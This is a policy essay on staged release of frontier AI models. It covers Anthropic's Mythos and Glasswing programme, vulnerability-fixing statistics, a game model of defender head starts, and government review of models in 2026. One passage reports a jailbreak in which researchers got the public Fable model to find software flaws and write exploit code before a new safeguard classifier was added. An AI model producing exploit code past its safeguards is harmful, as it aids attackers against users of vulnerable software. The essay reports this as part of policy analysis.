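On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that offered the model to selected defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The list price was $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

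The second stage came on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. This brought the number of organisations with access to about 200. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and it expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months.

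Anthropic split the model into a public version and a restricted one, and never set a date for giving everyone the full model. The public version, Claude Fable, is a Mythos-like model that came out around 10 June without the cyber capabilities, though a US government order interrupted access to both versions on 12 June (Sclafane, 2026, *Mythos Myths*). According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, at about a third of the Preview's price. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its verification scheme for security professionals and created three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). This arrangement can extend the defenders' head start for as long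 as Fable's safeguards hold and attackers can't get a comparable model elsewhere.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the clearest success. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. The comparison may overstate the difference between the models, because Mozilla's team had been working on such searches around the clock since February and may have looked harder the second time. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* adds that the official advisory credited Claude with only three catalogued vulnerabilities, so many of the 271 were probably minor, and that Mozilla thought an elite human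 researcher could have found them all. Still, Mozilla fixed them before the public could use the model, which it was well placed to do because it writes, tests and updates Firefox itself.

According to the programme's first progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades, by 22 May. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them in those two grades. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that when Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches its own products, the fix doesn't appear in Anthropic's public records. Outsiders can measure only the part of the programme that deals with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain.

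Anthropic searches this software for flaws itself, and outside security firms check many of the results before the reports go to maintainers. On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious ones (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). On 2 November, it listed 37,966 candidate flaws, 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

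A lower count of fixes also circulated in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) described how Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analyzed the ledger where Anthropic records individual findings. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic had yet to report another 193, and the rest were duplicates (1,654) or withdrawn (419). The dashboard's higher figure includes patches that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. Depending on the count, maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

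Garrity argues in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that fixing has stalled, because the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November while Anthropic found almost 12,000 new candidates. The dashboard shows more progress. Maintainers had added about 200 patches in the two months since September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 there. More than half of the open reports had also entered the ledger since September, so maintainers had had little time to deal with them.

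Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic had already listed under another entry, so the jump in duplicates is weak evidence for Garrity's further claim that other people are finding the same flaws first. Better evidence came in June, when VulnCheck found several patches that predated Anthropic's reports. In one case, the company AISLE had supplied a fix for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported the flaw.

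The main bottleneck is human labour. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had been able to review only about 6,000. Some maintainers had already asked it to send reports more slowly. By contrast, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these flaws were, but it attributes the speed to the companies fixing their own code. If that is right, control over the code can matter more for fixing flaws than having the strongest model.

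To get round the queue, Anthropic began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. This shifts the checking to people who are already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, and he had yet to decide on the other nine.

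VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had so far exploited two. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but fixing flaws early would also keep the number low. The security writer Bruce Schneier, discussing the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details. But publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so any programme of this kind involves some delay in outside checking.

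Anthropic has since shortened the time it gives maintainers to fix flaws before it publishes them. From January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update. The change makes sense if attackers will soon find the flaw anyway. But if a maintainer misses the deadline and no attacker knows of the flaw, publishing it creates the danger.

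### A model of the head start

*The Oracle's Gambit*, published in July 2026, examines how long such a head start should last. It models a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker, played in one-week rounds. The lab first chooses a window *W* of up to 48 weeks, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. If *W* = 0, both get the new model at the same time. The lab can also choose an embargo, in which neither gets it.

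Each week, the defender and the attacker can each attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The patch then reaches another 11% of machines each week. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then do damage every week in proportion to the share of machines still unpatched. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also reverse-engineer it. Shipping always takes one week, but every other step may fail, and its chance of success depends on the model in use.

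The lab's payoff is

*U* = *u* − *c*·*ℓ*,

where *u* is the defender's welfare (the damage avoided, less a small cost for each action), *ℓ* is the number of weeks the lab keeps the new model from the attacker, and *c* is what each of those weeks costs the lab. Landolt and colleagues set *c* at 0.05. One unit is the damage from one exploited flaw in one week when no machine has the patch.

If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 0.31, of building an exploit at 0.26, of writing a patch at 0.31 and of testing it at 0.37. When both sides have the model, the average times for a single flaw are

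attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks.

If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the chances of finding the flaw and building the exploit fall to 0.22 and 0.14. The attacker then needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 weeks, so the defender ships first on average.

The same sum for each model in the study shows how the race has changed:

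| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks until exploit is ready | Weeks until patch ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

With the two oldest models, the defender ships a patch before the attacker finishes, even though the defender has more steps to complete. With Opus 4.5, the attacker finishes first, because the estimated chance of building an exploit rises more than sixfold from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the chances of writing and testing a patch only about triple. The attacker's advantage therefore comes partly from newer models improving more at building exploits than at patching, and partly from the defender's extra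 steps. An embargo on Mythos Preview would leave both sides with Opus 4.6, and the attacker would still finish first.

Users can still be at risk when the patch ships first. In the last row, the patch has been out for a week and a half when the exploit is ready, but only about a sixth of machines have installed it. These averages also leave out a lot of random variation, so Landolt and colleagues solve the full game by working backwards from the last week.

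For two flaws and the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best early-access window for defenders is 24 weeks. The frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. The defender's welfare rises by 3.48 and the lab loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 from the delay, so the net gain is about 2.3. By contrast, when both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's welfare almost unchanged.

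To test these results, Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates at random and solved the game again for each of four successive model releases. Giving defenders early access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the release. These runs included only one flaw, and the median best window for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks. Adding a second flaw doubles the recommended window, so 168 days would be an unwise target.

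### What the model leaves out

The success rates are estimates from a language model, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a defensive specialist and a malware analyst, and estimate the rates from published test results. The random draws reflect how much the five answers differed but not any error they share, so 80% to 95% probably overstates how certain the result is.

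Landolt and colleagues also chose the cost of delay. They tried a range of values, found the band in which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum, and picked a value within it, so their finding of an intermediate window is partly built in. But they report that some early access remained best for Mythos Preview across the costs they examined, which makes the case for a head start stronger than the case for any particular length. They also note that a lab weighing its own costs may choose a shorter window than society would want.

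In the model, the attacker cannot get the new AI system before the window closes. In reality, someone might steal a partner's account, or a rival might sell a similar system after ten weeks, which would shorten a 24-week window to ten. The Feedbagel news aggregator page *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* carries a headline about unauthorised users reaching Mythos. A leak that benefits few people matters less than a public release, but the model can't represent this difference because it has only one attacker.

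The model also omits the defender's limited capacity, a problem visible in Glasswing's record. It covers at most three flaws, and its success rates don't fall when reports pile up. A 168-day window starting at Glasswing's launch would have closed on 22 September. At the autumn pace of about 200 patches every two months, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November. They may speed up, and many of the flaws are minor. But for software that depends on a few volunteers, extra maintainers might protect users more than extra weeks of exclusive access.

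### Weaknesses that no patch can fix

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a problem that would take much longer to fix. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a line of code won't fix them. Users have to move to different cryptography, such as the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST adopted to resist future quantum computers. Those standards rest on different mathematics, and the new findings don't affect them.

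The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They staged the release of the discovery as well as of the models that made it. With an ordinary software flaw, the maintainer needs the details to write a patch. Here the replacement already exists, so defenders can start switching to it without the details, which would mostly help attackers.

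Secrecy makes it harder to judge how urgent the work is. Anthropic and OpenAI described the findings as no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat in a statement on 2 December, but that the National Security Agency, in its own notice the same day, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. A bank deciding how much to spend on replacing its encryption this year can't check either description.

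Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Most organisations have less money and expertise, and many depend on suppliers who must switch first. If replacement across the economy took five years at an even pace, a 24-week head start would cover about 9% of systems. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards do not bind other labs, and according to the joint statement, American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

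## Whether staging gives regulators time

Anthropic and OpenAI can write safeguards for their own models, but only a government can bind every lab in a country. To act before a dangerous capability spreads, a government needs regulatory lead time, which is the time between when authorities learn of a capability and when it becomes widely usable. Officials have to notice the capability, understand it, make a rule about it and set up a way to enforce the rule.

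A long stage doesn't guarantee a long lead time. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January, opens it to selected customers in June and sells it to everyone in September. The regulator has eight months of lead time if the lab briefs it in January, but only three if it first reads about the model in June. If officials need two months to understand the model, six to make a rule and four to prepare enforcement, they finish four months after the September release in the first case and nine months after it in the second.

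Staging helps regulators most by alerting them that a model exists, provided the company announces the limited release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that until recently governments had learned of the most advanced models only when a company announced them or chose to give notice. Officials may still not know what a model can do, because, as *Frontier AI Regulation* warned, dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and stay hidden without intensive testing. David Janků, in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, adds that some dangers become apparent only after a model is in real use. Others, such as theft of the model, exist inside the lab before any release.

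### The Collingridge dilemma

As Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, the British scholar of technology David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but that nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow. In early 2019, a government could have restricted language models with little disruption because hardly anyone used them, but it would have been guessing about the harm. By 2025, with ChatGPT in mass use, it would have had much better evidence, but restrictions would have angered far more people.

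Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse because new versions come out in quick succession, their workings are opaque, and failures can cascade across many sectors.

Collingridge also proposed remedies that closely resemble staged deployment, and Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected them. He advised decision-makers to move in small steps, keep other options open, and prefer technologies whose faults they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. But he also warned that projects with long lead times and heavy capital costs are hard to redirect. Staging access doesn't solve that problem, because a lab that has signed contracts for data centres has committed itself before its first customer gets access.

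Knowing about a risk is only part of controlling it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, control takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, and the conditions that provide knowledge are often in tension with those that provide control. In staged deployment, a small first stage can provide knowledge early, but political support often comes from wide use or visible harm, which staging is meant to postpone.

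### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, assumes that dangerous capabilities will spread eventually. She calls the time before they do an adaptation buffer, which begins when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when it is widely available. Society can use this time to prepare in ways that need no new law, such as stockpiling protective equipment or helping power companies rework their security. Toner thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting capabilities earlier.

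Staging can give regulators time only until someone else offers an equivalent model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3 to show how quickly that can happen. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. If GPT-3's developer had limited it to selected customers until 2024, it would still have been making its other customers wait long after rivals had ended the regulators' extra time.

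Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing how far it spreads. Society can make harmful use harder, block the damage when someone tries it, or repair the damage afterwards. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, a company could hide its staff's contact details, train staff to recognise the emails, and plant false documents on its servers to mislead a thief. To adapt, people have to assess the risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it leaves more time for this cycle and lets a developer monitor how the first users behave.

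They also explain why people may not use the time. Governments, companies and the public may not agree on what the problem is, the responsible institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. Society took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely understood, so a few extra months would have made little difference. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances fast enough to create several new threats at once.

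### Stage lengths and rule-making times

The table compares two staged releases with the time governments took to act. The count starts with the release where a release prompted or strongly influenced a rule. For the state laws, it starts with a bill or a signature, so those rows leave out the time before lawmakers began.

| Process | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stages** | | | |
| GPT-2, from first to full version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 9 |
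| Mythos Preview to a public model without its cyber capabilities | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 2 |
| **Rules** | | | |
| ChatGPT to China's generative AI rules taking effect | 30 November 2022 | 15 August 2023 | 8½ |
| ChatGPT to EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 30 November 2022 | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| California, from the failed bill SB 1047 to SB 53 taking effect | February 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 23 |
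| New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to taking effect | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois's SB 315, from signature to taking effect | July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 5 |
| Mythos Preview to a US executive order | 7 April 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 2 |

(The law firm Paul Weiss gives the date of the public Mythos-class model. The EU enforcement date comes from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), and the starting dates of the New York and Illinois laws from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).)

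Only the Chinese rules and the US order would have fitted into a stage as long as GPT-2's, leaving aside Illinois, where the count omits drafting time. Technical standards, which regulators often rely on for detail, can take longer than laws. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that an international standard for managing AI risk took four to five years.

### Europe after ChatGPT

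The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. By then OpenAI had gradually released all of GPT-2 and had been gradually admitting customers to GPT-3 for ten months. Both releases were public knowledge, yet the proposal covered only systems with a specific intended purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers added the section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release.

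The idea of regulating general-purpose AI was slightly older than ChatGPT, however. EU governments discussed it during 2022, and their joint position of 6 December included some provisions on it. ChatGPT had launched only six days earlier, too recently to have prompted them. The launch made the subject urgent, and the European Parliament proposed much fuller duties in June 2023. But in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy, concerned for their own AI companies, proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the underlying models.

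Negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act in December 2023, about 12 months after ChatGPT's launch. The Act entered into force eight months later, its duties on general-purpose models began to apply 12 months after that, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers after another 12. Lawmakers deliberately gave companies and officials the last 24 of those 44 months to prepare.

If OpenAI had limited ChatGPT to selected users for nine months, negotiators working at the same speed would still have been three months from a deal when that stage ended. They might well have worked more slowly, since part of the pressure on them came from the number of people using ChatGPT.

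### The three state laws

In California, a political disagreement caused much of the delay. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models. Much of the industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. Wiener based much of SB 53 on their recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill that September. Staging a model's release over a longer period in 2024 would have helped only if it had produced evidence that settled the dispute.

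The delay may have had a benefit. Anton Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that SB 1047's thresholds, which were based on the computing power used in training, would have been poorly suited to classifying later models. Seventeen days before the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which improves its answers by reasoning for longer when a user asks a question. But another year did not solve the problem, because SB 53 also defines frontier models by training compute, though it requires a state department to recommend updates every year.

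New York largely followed California. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that reduced the fines and brought the bill closer to SB 53. Industry pressure and California's example explain those changes better than any model release.

When the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, two other states had already enacted laws on the same subject. The signing came three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the model may have added to the pressure to regulate, but the order of events doesn't establish that. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed while the Illinois bill was still pending that Congress write all three states' measures into federal law and then prevent states from making their own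 rules. A company that expects to be regulated has good reason to prefer a single federal standard to separate state rules.

### Washington after Mythos

The best example of a restricted release leading to government action is the US executive order of 2 June 2026, which invites labs to show their strongest models to the government before other partners. It came 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), doesn't name the model, but it directs agencies to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The technology site Tom's Hardware judged the order a clear response to Mythos and similar models, but also cited reports that the administration had been considering such reviews since at least the spring, so officials may have had the idea before Anthropic's announcement.

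Lobbying then changed the order's date and text. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that President Trump postponed signing a broader version on 21 May, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. According to a comparison of the drafts by the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the May version allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30.

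Officials had already written a stricter version of the order, and the dispute delayed the order by only 12 days, so a lack of time does not explain why it wasn't stricter. A longer period of restricted access to Mythos would have given both sides more time to argue, but there is no particular reason to think the advocates of stricter review would have won.

### Weeks for agencies, years for legislatures

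Agencies moved quickly in 2026 where they already had staff and legal powers. In early May, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release. *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026), a blog post, describes these as an extension of earlier arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The news site PPC Land reported that on 1 June, eight weeks after Mythos was announced, the European Commission confirmed that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to the model. The June order gave the US cybersecurity agency CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on protecting civilian government systems.

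A government can act faster still if it uses powers it already has. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the US directive interrupting access to Anthropic's public model came three days after the model launched. Germany also set up an AI security institute without waiting for new legislation. According to LawAI, the institute had begun by August 2026 with a small core drawn from two existing agencies, before the government had presented a full legal framework.

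Fast action did not always give people what they needed to prepare. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) found in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that two months after Mythos Preview appeared, technology officials at US agencies still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model or use it on their networks. The June order set a 60-day deadline for designing the framework under which labs would share models. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, roughly on time, but didn't publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Hospitals and state regulators can't plan around a framework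 they haven't seen, even if the labs that have seen it can follow it.

Legislatures have to agree on definitions, assemble majorities and give companies time to comply. China's generative AI rules took only eight and a half months because an administrative agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, could issue them without a new statute. Even so, the agency was catching up, because the spread of generative AI had left the terminology of China's earlier rules out of date, according to Tech Policy Press.

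### Did anyone use the time?

These cases support two conclusions about staging. The optimistic one is that visible releases produced the rules. ChatGPT turned a minor topic in the EU negotiations into a major one, and Mythos led an administration that disliked regulation to issue an order. On this view, developers should let governments see new capabilities early because officials respond to what they can see. Shakeel Hashim, in *Government control of AI has begun*, expects something similar of Congress, which acts mainly in a crisis, and suggests that the White House's improvised decisions about access might be one.

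A pessimist can reply that legislators acted only after AI was widely used and wasted the time that earlier stages gave them. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, published two years after GPT-2, did not cover general-purpose models. In late 2024, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. He later concluded in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that the country had lost much valuable time that year. Labs released one strong model after another during 2025, so lawmakers had warning. In late September 2026, nearly six months after Mythos Preview, the White House announced a second AI order and an accord with industry. The vice president presented them as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

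The stronger argument is that staging gives agencies time to act, but not legislatures. GPT-2's stages lasted more than four times as long as the interval between Mythos Preview and the June order, but produced no comparable response. The obvious difference is that OpenAI warned in 2019 of harms that might happen, while Mythos had found real flaws in software that governments used. A convincing demonstration seems to matter more than a long stage. But Mythos is a single case, and the scheme that followed is voluntary and can be canceled by a later president.

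Governments could make short stages more useful by doing the slow work beforehand. *Radical Optionality* argues that the capacity to govern AI takes so long to build that governments which wait for certainty may have no time left to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding in advance which developments should make officials reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing multi-week software projects by itself. It also warns that annual assessments will be too slow if progress is fast.

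A legislature could go further and pass a law that lets an agency draft limits in advance and impose them once a model shows a specified ability. In the example of the model that goes on general sale in September, officials would still need two months to understand the model. If they then needed only two weeks to apply the limits, and inspectors were already in place, they would finish within the three months that began in June.

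It is hard to choose a trigger that will still make sense when officials need it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that frontier laws rely heavily on the scale of initial training, just as companies are finding other ways to improve their models, such as reasoning at the time of use. A trigger based on a model's capabilities would be less affected by such changes, but officials could apply it only if tests reliably detected those capabilities.

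## When a government decides who gets access first

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 contains a trigger based on a model's cyber capabilities. Under the text the White House published, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of those capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies and let the government use it for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model before other customers.

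Under the order, the 30 days run before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, although news reports mostly described them as a review before public release. In the first stage, only the government has the model, and in the second, the partners have it too. Any head start for outside defenders comes from the second stage, and the order doesn't say how long that stage should last.

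The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. But the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) pointed out that this clause does not mention export controls, and that a model the scheme covers because of its cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for them. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

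### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to some partners in Project Glasswing. US and British government testers helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received a directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Quartz (2026) put the notice period at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

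The directive did not detail the security concern. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt a model past its safeguards. They had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor. In the company's tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit code.

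Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it had some outside support. In O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, the security expert Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, saw no risk that other public models didn't already pose. The administration may also have had a broader motive. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive* cites an Axios report that the administration wanted a pause so that the "national security apparatus" could be "hardened".

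On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, while the public still had no access to Fable, the safer version. The government could vet a small group of defenders, but any Fable customer might repeat the jailbreak. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government broader early access to important new models, warn it promptly about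 serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. As Cyber Security News (2026) reported, Commerce cited Anthropic's commitments when it lifted the controls, and reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

### Thirteen days of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to roughly 20 undisclosed customers on 26 June, hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5.

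OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes testing whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work without needless refusals or delays. In OpenAI's own tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the flagship version, Sol, had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself.

The models went on general release on 9 July. Commerce had approved their release after further government testing, according to an Axios report cited in Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman credited a "collaborative back and forth" with officials for "many changes" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". This is the best public evidence that the review improved anything,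 but it is weak, because "many changes" could mean fixing a serious flaw that officials found or making a few adjustments to the refusal rules.

### What is known about the framework

In early August, the administration showed the unpublished framework for these reviews to selected companies. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the meetings or spoke to attendees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A reviewer can still ask for tighter safeguards at that point, but 30 days is probably too late to change how the developer trained the model.

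Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and the company has to limit its own employees' access. If companies follow this rule, the review also restricts internal deployment, which most staged releases don't.

The framework does not cover open-weight models, including the Chinese models closest to the American frontier. It depends on companies wanting to stay in the US government's "good graces", as a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese labs don't have that motive.

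At least one later flagship, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, went through the process. Released on 3 September, it was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists many new protections for Astra, such as monitoring every session in which the model uses tools, but credits none of them to the government.

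Unless companies or officials choose to tell them, outsiders can't learn which of the other autumn flagship models the government reviewed. They also may not learn what the reviewers found. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented its executive order.

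### What a government can add

The main argument for letting a government choose the first users is that it may have information a lab lacks. An intelligence agency might know that a hostile state is already probing a particular water company, which a lab can't discover by testing its own model. The agency could ask the lab to give that company early access, or warn the company directly. A government can also reach defenders whom a lab has little commercial reason to seek out. The June order directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reported flaws and coordinate patches. The Next Web reported that the White House had launched a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate AI-assisted cyber defence.

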